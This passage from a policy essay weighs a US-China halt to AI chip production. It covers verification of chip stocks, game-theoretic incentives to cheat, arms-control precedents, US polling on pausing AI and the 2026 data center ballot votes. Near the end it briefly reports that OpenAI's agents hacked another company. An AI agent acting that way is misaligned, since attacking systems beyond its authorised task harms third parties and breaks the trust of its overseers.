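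The two leaders' public statements roughly fit this. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that when they met at the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Donald Trump resisted curbs. They repeated these positions at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the trailing country gives up very little by speaking in favour of safety, and neither government has proposed limiting chip production.

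Experts disagree about what China wants. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export controls in the Biden White House, argues that Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. His interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, had just returned from China, where he found academics and company heads debating how to keep models aligned with human intentions. Both men could be right, because the academics and company heads Mallaby describes meeting do not set Chinese policy.

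China's spending on its own chip industry suggests that Beijing would be reluctant to stop, and it is probably better evidence than anything Chinese leaders say about safety. McGuire estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. He says that Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's, and that Huawei's own plans imply it will be 17 times better in two years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy while they built up their own supply, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both men have reasons to say that American controls are working. If they are right, China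 would lose little production now by halting, but it would have to abandon its attempt at independence while still far behind and trust Washington not to restart.

### What monitoring can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored buildings, checking that monitored chips are used according to the rules, and finding hidden chips. They expect the third task to fail first.

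New production is much easier to watch. Factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and the two researchers expect this to remain true for several years. Even after that, a secret factory should be easier to find than the small data centers inspectors would then be looking for. Stopping production would also make the search for hidden chips easier, because no new chips would be added and the existing ones would gradually wear out.

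How hard that stock is to find depends on how much of it is in one place. The sizes below are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| Size of site | Approximate power use | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very likely; hiding it would be difficult but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually, unless the owner deliberately hides it |
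| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Often not; from outside it resembles a hospital or an office block |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Rarely; it fits in a shipping container |

The 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, so intelligence agencies may do better. A 100,000-chip training run like GPT-6 Astra's is well above it today. If better methods cut the number of chips needed by 3x a year, the same run could be down to 10,000 chips in about two years. At 60x a year, that could happen in about seven months. These times are slightly too short, because Astra's chips are probably more powerful than H100s.

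Inspectors in China would start with a large gap in their records. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million frontier chips to China but cannot identify which company owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't explain how the two governments would check each other's inspections or what would happen after they found a violation.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes a stricter standard for any such agreement than the ability to detect violations. The other side must learn of a violation early enough to stop it before the balance of power changes.

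### When cheating pays

The proposal for a hardwired pause answers the fear of cheating with a standard argument from game theory. A country might gain by cheating if the choice came only once. But the United States and China would face the same choice every year, and a country that expected to be caught would have to weigh one good year against many bad ones. Mint gives no numbers, so the payoffs here are only illustrative. Each cell shows what a year is worth to the United States, then to China.

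| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single year, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that a cheat collects 5 a year until the other side finds out, after which both countries race for good and get 1 a year. Let $d$ be the chance of detection each year and $w$ the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. If $T$ is the yearly payoff from cheating, $R$ from a mutual halt and $P$ from a race, cheating does not pay as long as:

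$$d \geq \frac{T - R}{R - P} \times \frac{1 - w}{w}$$

The next table shows the chance of detection this requires, first with the payoffs above and then with the payoff from cheating raised from 5 to 13.

| Weight on next year | Detection needed if cheating is worth 5 | Detection needed if cheating is worth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% a year | 56% a year |
| 0.7 | 43% a year | No rate is high enough |
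| 0.5 | 100% a year | No rate is high enough |

Governments can therefore keep an agreement going despite quite poor inspections, but only if they are patient and cheating brings no more than a moderate advantage. If the advantage is large enough, even certain detection won't deter cheating, because the cheater still gets a year's head start.

Doubts about the agreement have the same effect as impatience. If a government that places a weight of 0.9 on the future believes there is a 20% chance each year that the agreement will collapse even if it complies, it should act as though its weight were 0.72. The detection rate needed to deter cheating then rises from 11% to 39%. If an American election could bring in a president hostile to the deal, China would be more likely to cheat well before the vote.

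The biggest weakness of the argument is that it assumes the game continues. A country that secretly built a decisive lead could win before anyone punished it. If the chance of detection is 11% each year, a country that cheats has a better than even chance of staying hidden for five years. If it is 43%, the country would stay hidden for five years only about 6% of the time, but a two-year project would still stay hidden about a third of the time. So the detection rates in the table are too low if cheating can win the race outright. An agreement is much safer when a hidden project needs many years, and a thorough count of existing chips should make that the case.

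Each country could believably threaten to resume the race if the other cheated, because it would want to resume anyway, but the American threat is stronger. If the United States returned to full production, China would face a rival with about 25 times Huawei's output, while a Chinese return would hurt the United States far less. China would need another threat, and it could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and chip-making equipment. It has suspended its export controls on them only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

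### The places that host the factories

Export controls give the United States strong leverage over foreign chip factories because, according to McGuire, every advanced factory needs American technology. The first Trump administration used these controls in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the Biden administration later extended the method to all of China. Five companies make most advanced chip-making equipment. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research are American, ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese.

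The Dutch and Japanese governments have cooperated before, restricting sales of advanced chip-making tools to China in 2023 under American pressure. But their companies could still sell to everyone else, and if AI chip production were halted, those customers would stop buying too. South Korea would lose even more, because its memory makers now earn so much from AI chips.

Taiwan poses a different problem because Beijing claims the island and would not accept it as a party to a treaty, while Taipei would not want Chinese inspectors inside TSMC. Taiwan does not belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency has inspected its nuclear sites for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A similar body could inspect Taiwan's chip factories under the same kind of arrangement. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries would defend the island partly because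 they need its chips, so Taipei would probably ask for new security guarantees, which Beijing would strongly oppose, in return for closing production lines.

If Washington were determined and paid generous compensation, all four would probably comply. They are therefore a smaller obstacle than the two powers themselves.

### What if the United States acted alone?

A December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk supports the AI Futures Project's argument that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies had no American models to follow.

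A company slightly behind the leaders can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can also buy last year's training data cheaply, copy methods that others have already tested, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

The estimate combines two methods. Epoch AI compared the release dates of models with similar abilities and found that China trailed by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the gap from computing power. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, based on how abilities have risen with computing power in the past. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to Epoch's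 seven months.

The distillation figure is the least certain part, because it relies on a few published experiments, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. It would also add two months to the estimate of China's current lag, because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. American companies are trying to make distillation harder, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But resellers still sell Chinese customers access to American models, and companies cannot easily hide the steps a model takes when it writes code on a customer's computer.

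These numbers give a rough idea of how far the United States could slow down. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half of the computing power they use to improve their models, they would lose about three months of their 13-month advantage. If they gave up nine tenths, they would lose about 11 months. Chinese companies would also have fewer new models to learn from, which would offset some of the loss. The United States could therefore probably slow down moderately and stay ahead, but if it stopped training completely, Chinese companies would eventually catch up and overtake it.

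A production halt is safer for the United States than a training pause. If the United States and its allies stopped making AI chips and China refused to join, American companies could keep training on the chips they already had. If Huawei started from 4% of Nvidia's output and doubled its production every year, it would take until the fifth year to make as much computing power as Nvidia made in 2026 alone. The race objection is therefore weaker against a plain production halt than against the hardwired pause. But a halt without China would make Beijing's chip programme more urgent and would probably provoke retaliation over rare earths.

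### What nuclear treaties suggest

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the most cited precedent. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring them. Free Beacon considers the treaty a failure because four more countries have since built the bomb. Free Beacon also argues that American promises of protection, rather than the treaty, persuaded most allies not to build nuclear weapons.

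Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can point out that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and that only North Korea joined and then left to test a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. Emery‑Xu and colleagues credit the treaty's success to the superpowers, which protected countries that complied and threatened those that did not. They and Free Beacon agree about much of what worked. The more serious problem with the comparison is that the treaty let the great powers keep their own weapons, whereas a chip halt would require the United States and China to restrain themselves.

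The treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals are better comparisons. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The monitoring at Votkinsk continued until 2009 under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991. Its successor, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

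The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, deeply distrusted each other but still let foreigners monitor a weapons factory for two decades, longer than the hardwired pause is meant to last. But the treaties did not survive the wider breakdown in relations. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations for years. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

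Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any arms treaty is a good precedent for stopping AI. They find no clear case of major powers giving up the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute:

- The 1972 ban on biological weapons gave up something that could harm its own user and that nuclear weapons did better. The Soviet Union violated the ban anyway.
- The limits on missile defences, also agreed in 1972, covered systems that barely worked. The United States withdrew once they began to look useful.
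- The START treaties cut arsenals that were already large enough to deter an attack, so an extra warhead added little.

The missiles destroyed under the 1987 treaty also fit this pattern, because both sides kept similar ones on submarines and aircraft. But the three researchers go too far in saying that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those smaller countries face, since Votkinsk is at least a partial exception.

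Frontier AI looks like a hard case by this standard. Inference-only chips could provide much of what businesses get from AI today, but they are no substitute for a better model if a rival is building one. The next model might also be worth more than the last, whereas each missile added to a large arsenal is worth less. The finding would matter less if governments came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, because they would then be giving up something that could harm its own user, as they did with biological weapons.

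### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

Mallaby supported the 2022 American chip controls but now has doubts. He argues that Washington could have prioritised either staying ahead of China or keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. By choosing to stay ahead, it may have lost China's help with the other goal. McGuire replies that the Biden administration considered cooperation and rejected it. Officials did not expect China to cooperate in good faith and thought managing the technology jointly would be far more dangerous than keeping a large American lead.

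Some supporters of controls think they could help bring about an agreement. They argue that China will agree to stop only if it is losing. Critics answer that the United States already has plenty of leverage but lacks China's trust. In the repeated game, if controls reduced China's yearly payoff from a race from 1 to 0, the detection rate needed to deter China from cheating would fall from 11% to 7%. But if controls also convinced Beijing that the agreement had a 20% chance of collapsing each year, the required rate would rise to 26%. The loss of trust outweighs the gain in leverage in this example, but a smaller loss might not.

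So far, new controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese firms might use them in data centers. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures, yet the two leaders met as planned. China's official account of the meeting does not mention chips. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated quietly on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while they opposed each other on almost everything else. This cooperation helped each side keep control of its weapons without giving any up, so it is a better model for sharing safety methods than for a halt.

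### The dialogue so far

The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026, along with a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue: in the government texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

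Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, in remarks quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have published the results of a formal session that month.

The clearest outcome was an agreement that Bessent said the presidents had reached in Shenzhen, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This broadens a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained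 how anyone would check compliance. On 20 November, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

None of this limits chips, training or data centers. The dialogue may be useful for a later halt, because it lets officials discuss incidents and inspection methods in advance. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation on the agenda. An agreement there to exchange figures on chip stocks, or the locations of large data centers, would be the first step that inspectors could use to verify a halt.

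## What the public supports and how much it counts

An American president who wanted to halt AI chip production would have to persuade voters as well as the Chinese government. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 nearly all the communities that voted on data centers chose to restrict them. Campaigners cite both as signs that a halt could win support. But the ballots and the main polls were about other measures, and Congress has often failed to act even when large majorities wanted it to.

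### What pollsters asked about a pause

Two polls in the autumn of 2026 asked Americans to choose between pausing AI and continuing. A London research firm ran the first for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote. The second was CNBC's, described in UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. A third poll, by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, asked only about the speed of development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

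| Poll | Who answered | Choice | All | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause development of more advanced AI, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | Harris voters: 58% pause, 28% continue | Trump voters: 44% pause, 40% continue |
| CNBC, 14–18 October | 1,000 registered voters | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue | Democrats: 70% pause | MAGA supporters: 27% pause, 55% continue |
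| AP-NORC, October | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast | Democrats: about three quarters too fast | Republicans: about half too fast |

In Politico's poll, more voters in both parties favoured pausing than continuing, but support for a pause fell just short of a majority overall. Trump voters favoured a pause by only four points, which is within the margin of error if they made up about a third of the sample. Krueger cites this poll and a September poll by The Wall Street Journal as evidence that Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, but Politico's results support a more modest claim.

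CNBC's result is better evidence for Krueger's view because the question included the main argument against a pause, competition with China, and 52% still chose to pause.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a contrasting result from another September poll, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and they hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. The CBS and CNBC results are compatible if people think of a pause as short and ending when Congress acts. A ten-year halt to the production of training-capable chips would be much closer to the complete stop that very few people wanted.

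None of these questions concerned chip production or a ban on superintelligence. Citing them in support of a chip halt assumes that people who want AI to slow down would also accept this way of slowing it. Some probably would, but a chip halt also needs an agreement with China, and Americans are much more divided about that than about being cautious with AI. In a May poll reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

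Public caution about AI also goes back years. In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A think tank that favours caution commissioned the survey, so its wording may have increased support for slowing down, but a 64-point margin is large. More than three years later, Congress still has not limited the pace of development.

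### How wording changes the answer

Small differences in a poll question can change the result by tens of points. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 80% of voters in December 2025 chose a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. When CNBC's question offered a pause as the alternative to competing with China, only 52% chose it. Unlike a pause, a careful approach doesn't require anyone to stop, and it has no downside in the abstract.

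The figures on extinction also depend on which answers are counted. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* comes from Politico's summary of its own poll and includes the 26% who saw only a moderate risk. Without them, the figure is 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

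Questions about data centers show how much the response options matter. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) let people answer "neither". The September New York Times and Siena University poll, covered in TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), asked about construction anywhere in the country, while CNBC asked people about their own area.

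| Poll | Where the data centers would be | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | In your area | 49% | 21% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | In the United States | 61% | 34% |
| CNBC, October | Within 10 miles of your home | 63% | 13% |

Annenberg found opposition just short of a majority because 30% of its respondents chose "neither". Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that Gallup found 70% disapproval of data centers at about the same time. Many people who oppose data centers when they have to choose a side apparently have no strong opinion. Support also falls as the policy becomes more drastic. In the Times poll, 61% of likely voters opposed building data centers for AI, but only 38% supported a total ban on new ones.

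A chip halt would have to survive a campaign that stressed its costs, such as a possible recession, losses in retirement savings and more expensive AI services. None of the poll questions about a pause mentioned these costs. Polls on climate policy have often found that support falls steeply when the question includes a monthly price.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) uses a method that could partly test this. Its questionnaire on AI policy takes about 20 minutes and gives people background and arguments for and against each policy before asking for a decision. A better test for a chip halt would randomly assign respondents to four groups, all of which would read a plain description of the halt. One group would read nothing more, one would also read an estimate of the halt's cost, one would also read that China might cheat, and one would read both additions.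 The differences between the groups would show how much each argument changes support. Comparing separate polls is a poor substitute because they differ in date and sample as well as wording.

### How much voters care

A politician who is deciding whether to support a halt needs to know how many people would change their vote over it. Let $S$ and $O$ be the shares of voters who support and oppose a measure, and $c_S$ and $c_O$ the chances that a supporter or an opponent switches their vote because of it. Supporting the measure gains a candidate roughly:

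$$\text{net gain} = S \times c_S - O \times c_O$$

With CNBC's figures of 52% in support and 32% opposed, opponents need to be only about 1.6 times as likely as supporters to switch their vote over the issue to cancel out the majority. If 5% of supporters and 10% of opponents would switch, a candidate who takes the popular side loses a net 0.6 points. People whose jobs or savings depend on the chip industry could easily be that much more likely to switch than people with a general worry about AI.

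The evidence on how highly the public prioritizes AI is mixed. Voters in the Times poll put economic and foreign policy well ahead of data centers. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but people can rate many issues as important at once. Fear of extinction, which motivates most proposals for a chip halt, is also less common than other worries about AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

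Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. CNBC found that 32% of voters trusted Democrats more on data center expansion, 24% trusted Republicans more and 27% chose neither. In the Times poll, Republicans led by 42% to 40%. Either party could still win voters over, but it can't yet count on gaining support by acting.

Republican opinion matters more to the chances of a halt than the national average suggests. Democrats will lack 60 votes in the Senate, so a halt would need votes from Republican senators, and their party's most committed voters prefer continuing to halting by two to one. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate.

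### The votes of November 2026

Krueger writes that 40 of the 41 data center measures on local ballots went against the industry. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms this, finding that 40 of 41 measures across ten states produced new limits or requirements. Other totals differ because the counts cover different dates or measures. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that restrictions won 46 of the 47 votes decided during 2026, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks elections. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

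Opponents of data centers won by wide margins, but in small places. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. More than 100 million Americans have voted in each recent midterm, so fewer than three voters in a thousand voted on these measures. About half of the measures were in Ohio.

Many of the measures were also milder than a ban, though The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six localities that banned construction outright. A common type in the Midwest applies only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and some last just 180 days. At roughly one megawatt per thousand chips, a 25-megawatt site could hold about a quarter of the chips OpenAI needed to train GPT-6 Astra. The caps therefore rule out the largest training sites in those towns, but developers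 can build them elsewhere.

Krueger's other main example is Texas, where Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate stop to data center construction. The issue may well have helped her, but it is much harder to show that it decided the race, because Democrats gained ground across the country. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups* (2026) describes a survey of more than 100,000 voters in which young, Hispanic and poorer voters had all moved towards the Democrats since 2024. Most voters said that inflation had caused them at least moderate hardship. James Talarico, the Democrat in the Texas Senate race, also won, with about 60% of Hispanic voters, though he had called only for tighter restrictions on data centers. Abbott had himself restricted the industry by pausing new data center connections to the power grid.

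In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat by 50% to 45% after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Keith Durkin, who directs a civic institute at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against reading too much into such results, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a national data center moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. The count shows that candidates could promise a moratorium and win, but not that the promise won them votes, because the paper doesn't report how many such candidates lost or how other Democrats did in similar districts. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, was re-elected after calling for a moratorium, so Democrats are no longer the only candidates who have won after supporting one. Still,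 47 members are less than a tenth of Congress.

### Were voters objecting to AI or to the buildings?

Krueger argues that the midterms "weren't really about data centers" and that voters want a pause on AI itself. Most reporting from the campaigns gives more ordinary reasons. A Florida organiser told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people at the door almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Mother Jones also traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups had fought pollution from an xAI data center and demanded a say in what companies built near them.

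The Times poll allows a rough comparison because respondents named their biggest concern about data centers. About 62% named water or the environment, the effect on local communities and resources, or the local economy and jobs, while 28% named distrust of AI or concerns about its regulation. In Georgia, voters who opposed more data centers gave similar reasons, chiefly the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

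The measures also fit the local explanation because they are written in terms of megawatts, land and water. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a developer could still train a dangerous model in a building with more efficient cooling.

Some opposition to data centers seems to come from not wanting to live near one, rather than from wanting to stop AI, which would be a reason to object to a data center anywhere. Among Trump voters, 49% supported building data centers in the United States, but only 29% of MAGA supporters would support one within 10 miles of their home. The two groups are not identical, but MAGA supporters should, if anything, be more supportive of the president's AI policy. Proximity doesn't explain all the opposition, though, since 61% of likely voters opposed data centers even in the country as a whole.

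CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed data centers in their communities, and more than half called the issue a major factor in their choice. But in the wider exit poll (CBS News, 2026), the economy was the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. People may reject data centers because they fear AI, or come to dislike AI because it raises their electricity bills. Both explanations predict that voters with different views of AI would also have different views of data centers, as they did, so the poll can't tell them apart. A pollster could do so by asking opponents whether they would accept a data center that paid for its own power and used little water. Those who still refused would be better candidates for Krueger's coalition.

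Krueger is probably right that many Americans want a pause, but the evidence comes from polls that asked about one. The local votes mostly show that people don't want to pay for AI's infrastructure or live near it.

These campaigns also succeeded under conditions that a chip halt lacks. The group Data Center Resistance estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, yet lost almost everywhere. Mancur Olson expected small groups with a lot at stake to organise, and the people living around a proposed data center are such a group. A chip halt would have no such group behind it, and it wouldn't lower anyone's bill the following month.

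### How a data center moratorium differs from a chip halt

The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is a national counterpart to the local campaigns. It would ban additional AI computing power in the United States and related exports. According to Free Beacon, which opposes the bill, its sponsors say it would end a global race that could destroy hundreds of millions of jobs or produce an AI that destroys the planet. Its aims are therefore closer to Krueger's than to those of the local measures, though it targets the same buildings as they do.

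Under a data center moratorium alone, new chips could still replace older ones in existing buildings or go to data centers abroad. The bill's limit on exports is important because of this second possibility. If new chips did twice as much work per watt every two years, an American company that could not add any power capacity would still double its computing power in that time by replacing its chips. That is much slower than the tenfold growth MIRI forecast, but a production halt would allow no such growth.

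| Measure | Chip factories | Existing American data centers | Data centers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local limits | Keep producing | Can install newer chips | Can keep growing |
| National moratorium without export limits | Keep producing for replacement and export | Can install newer chips | Can grow faster, with chips that Americans would have bought |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Lose much of their market | Depends on whether newer chips count as "additional" computing power | Lose American supplies |
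| Chip production halt | Stop making AI chips | Keep the chips they have | Keep the chips they have |
| Hardwired pause | Make inference-only chips | Gradually replace training-capable chips | Same, in countries that take part |

If the bill counted newer chips in old buildings as additional computing power, it would nearly halt chip sales to American buyers. China could continue with its own chips, and Free Beacon objects that the plan would let other countries overtake America's leading companies.

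The two policies would satisfy different voters. A full production halt would soon end the data center boom because there would be no new chips to put in the buildings. Under the hardwired pause, companies would still need data centers to run inference-only chips, and might build many more. Voters who oppose data centers because of their electricity bills would gain little from a rule limiting which calculations the chips can do. Campaigners for the hardwired pause therefore cannot assume that opponents of data centers will support it.

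Local limits on new data centers may strengthen some AI companies. The National Law Review notes that existing sites face less new competition and could charge higher rents. Companies that already own large data centers would then have a reason to tolerate or quietly welcome the limits.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest test of whether public support can stop the production of a dangerous technology. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like a chip halt, the freeze was a demand people could understand without following the details of an arms treaty, and it depended on a rival country also stopping.

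The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly. In June 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze that September, and in November nine more states voted on one and all but Arizona approved it. About 60% of those voting supported the freeze, and national polls usually put support above 70%.

These ballots reached far more people than the data center measures of 2026 and put the policy itself to a vote, but they were only advisory. President Reagan opposed a freeze, arguing that it would preserve Soviet advantages and be hard to verify. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983, after the midterms, it passed a weakened version by 278 to 149, and later that month it voted to fund development of the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate blocked the freeze resolution that October,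 by 58 votes to 40. Even if it had passed, the resolution would not have forced the president to stop making weapons.

Public support for a nuclear freeze was also less firm than it looked, and it fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat undetected or end up ahead. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan. Millions of people who wanted a freeze evidently voted for Reagan anyway, because they cared more about the economy or trusted him on other grounds.

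Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, argues that it pushed Reagan towards arms control and a less warlike tone. In 1982 Reagan opened talks on reducing long-range weapons and began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Others mostly credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or the American military build-up that the campaign had opposed. The 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles went further than a freeze by requiring both countries to destroy a whole class of weapons, but by then the mass movement had faded. The campaign's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the change of leadership in Moscow.

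Opponents of AI have one advantage over the nuclear freeze campaign, which is that rising electricity bills give people a personal reason to stay involved. Several politicians who supported data centers have just lost their seats. But the freeze had statewide ballot victories, a majority in the House and polls that asked about the actual proposal, and it still could not overcome a hostile president and Senate. A chip halt has none of these yet. If Wittner is right, though, a campaign can fail to win its main demand and still make a president more willing to negotiate. For a chip halt, the first sign would probably be a change in what Washington will discuss with Beijing.

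## How incidents, insiders and political leaders have changed what is discussed

At the start of 2026, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had a bill to ban superintelligence. By the end of September both did, and the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. During those months, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. But none of the new bills would limit AI chip production, and research on how sudden events change policy helps explain why.

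### Why a shock helps some proposals and not others

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government in the late 1970s to find out why Congress takes up some ideas and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three "streams" that develop largely independently:

- Problems: conditions that officials think they should do something about, often because of new figures or a disaster.
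- Policies: proposals that specialists work out and revise, sometimes for years before any politician wants them.
- Politics: elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

Major changes are most likely when the three come together, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Someone then has to persuade officials that a particular proposal solves the problem that worries them. Windows rarely stay open for long, because attention moves on or officials feel they have already done something.

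Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are one way a window can open. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests worse harm to come, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters did more to change policy where an organised group of experts was already pressing for particular measures.

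For example, Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later, increasing shippers' liability and requiring new tankers to have double hulls. Both ideas were much older than the spill.

If this research is right, a shock mainly helps proposals that somebody has already worked out and that have sponsors in government. A chip halt meets only part of that description. Researchers have written a draft treaty and, since October, a plan for inference-only chips, but no legislator has turned either into a bill. The shocks of 2026 should therefore have helped other measures. (Kingdon's model can explain almost any outcome afterwards, since one can always say that a window was not really open. Looking at which proposals were ready before the shock makes for a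 fairer test.)

### The July attack and the warnings from insiders

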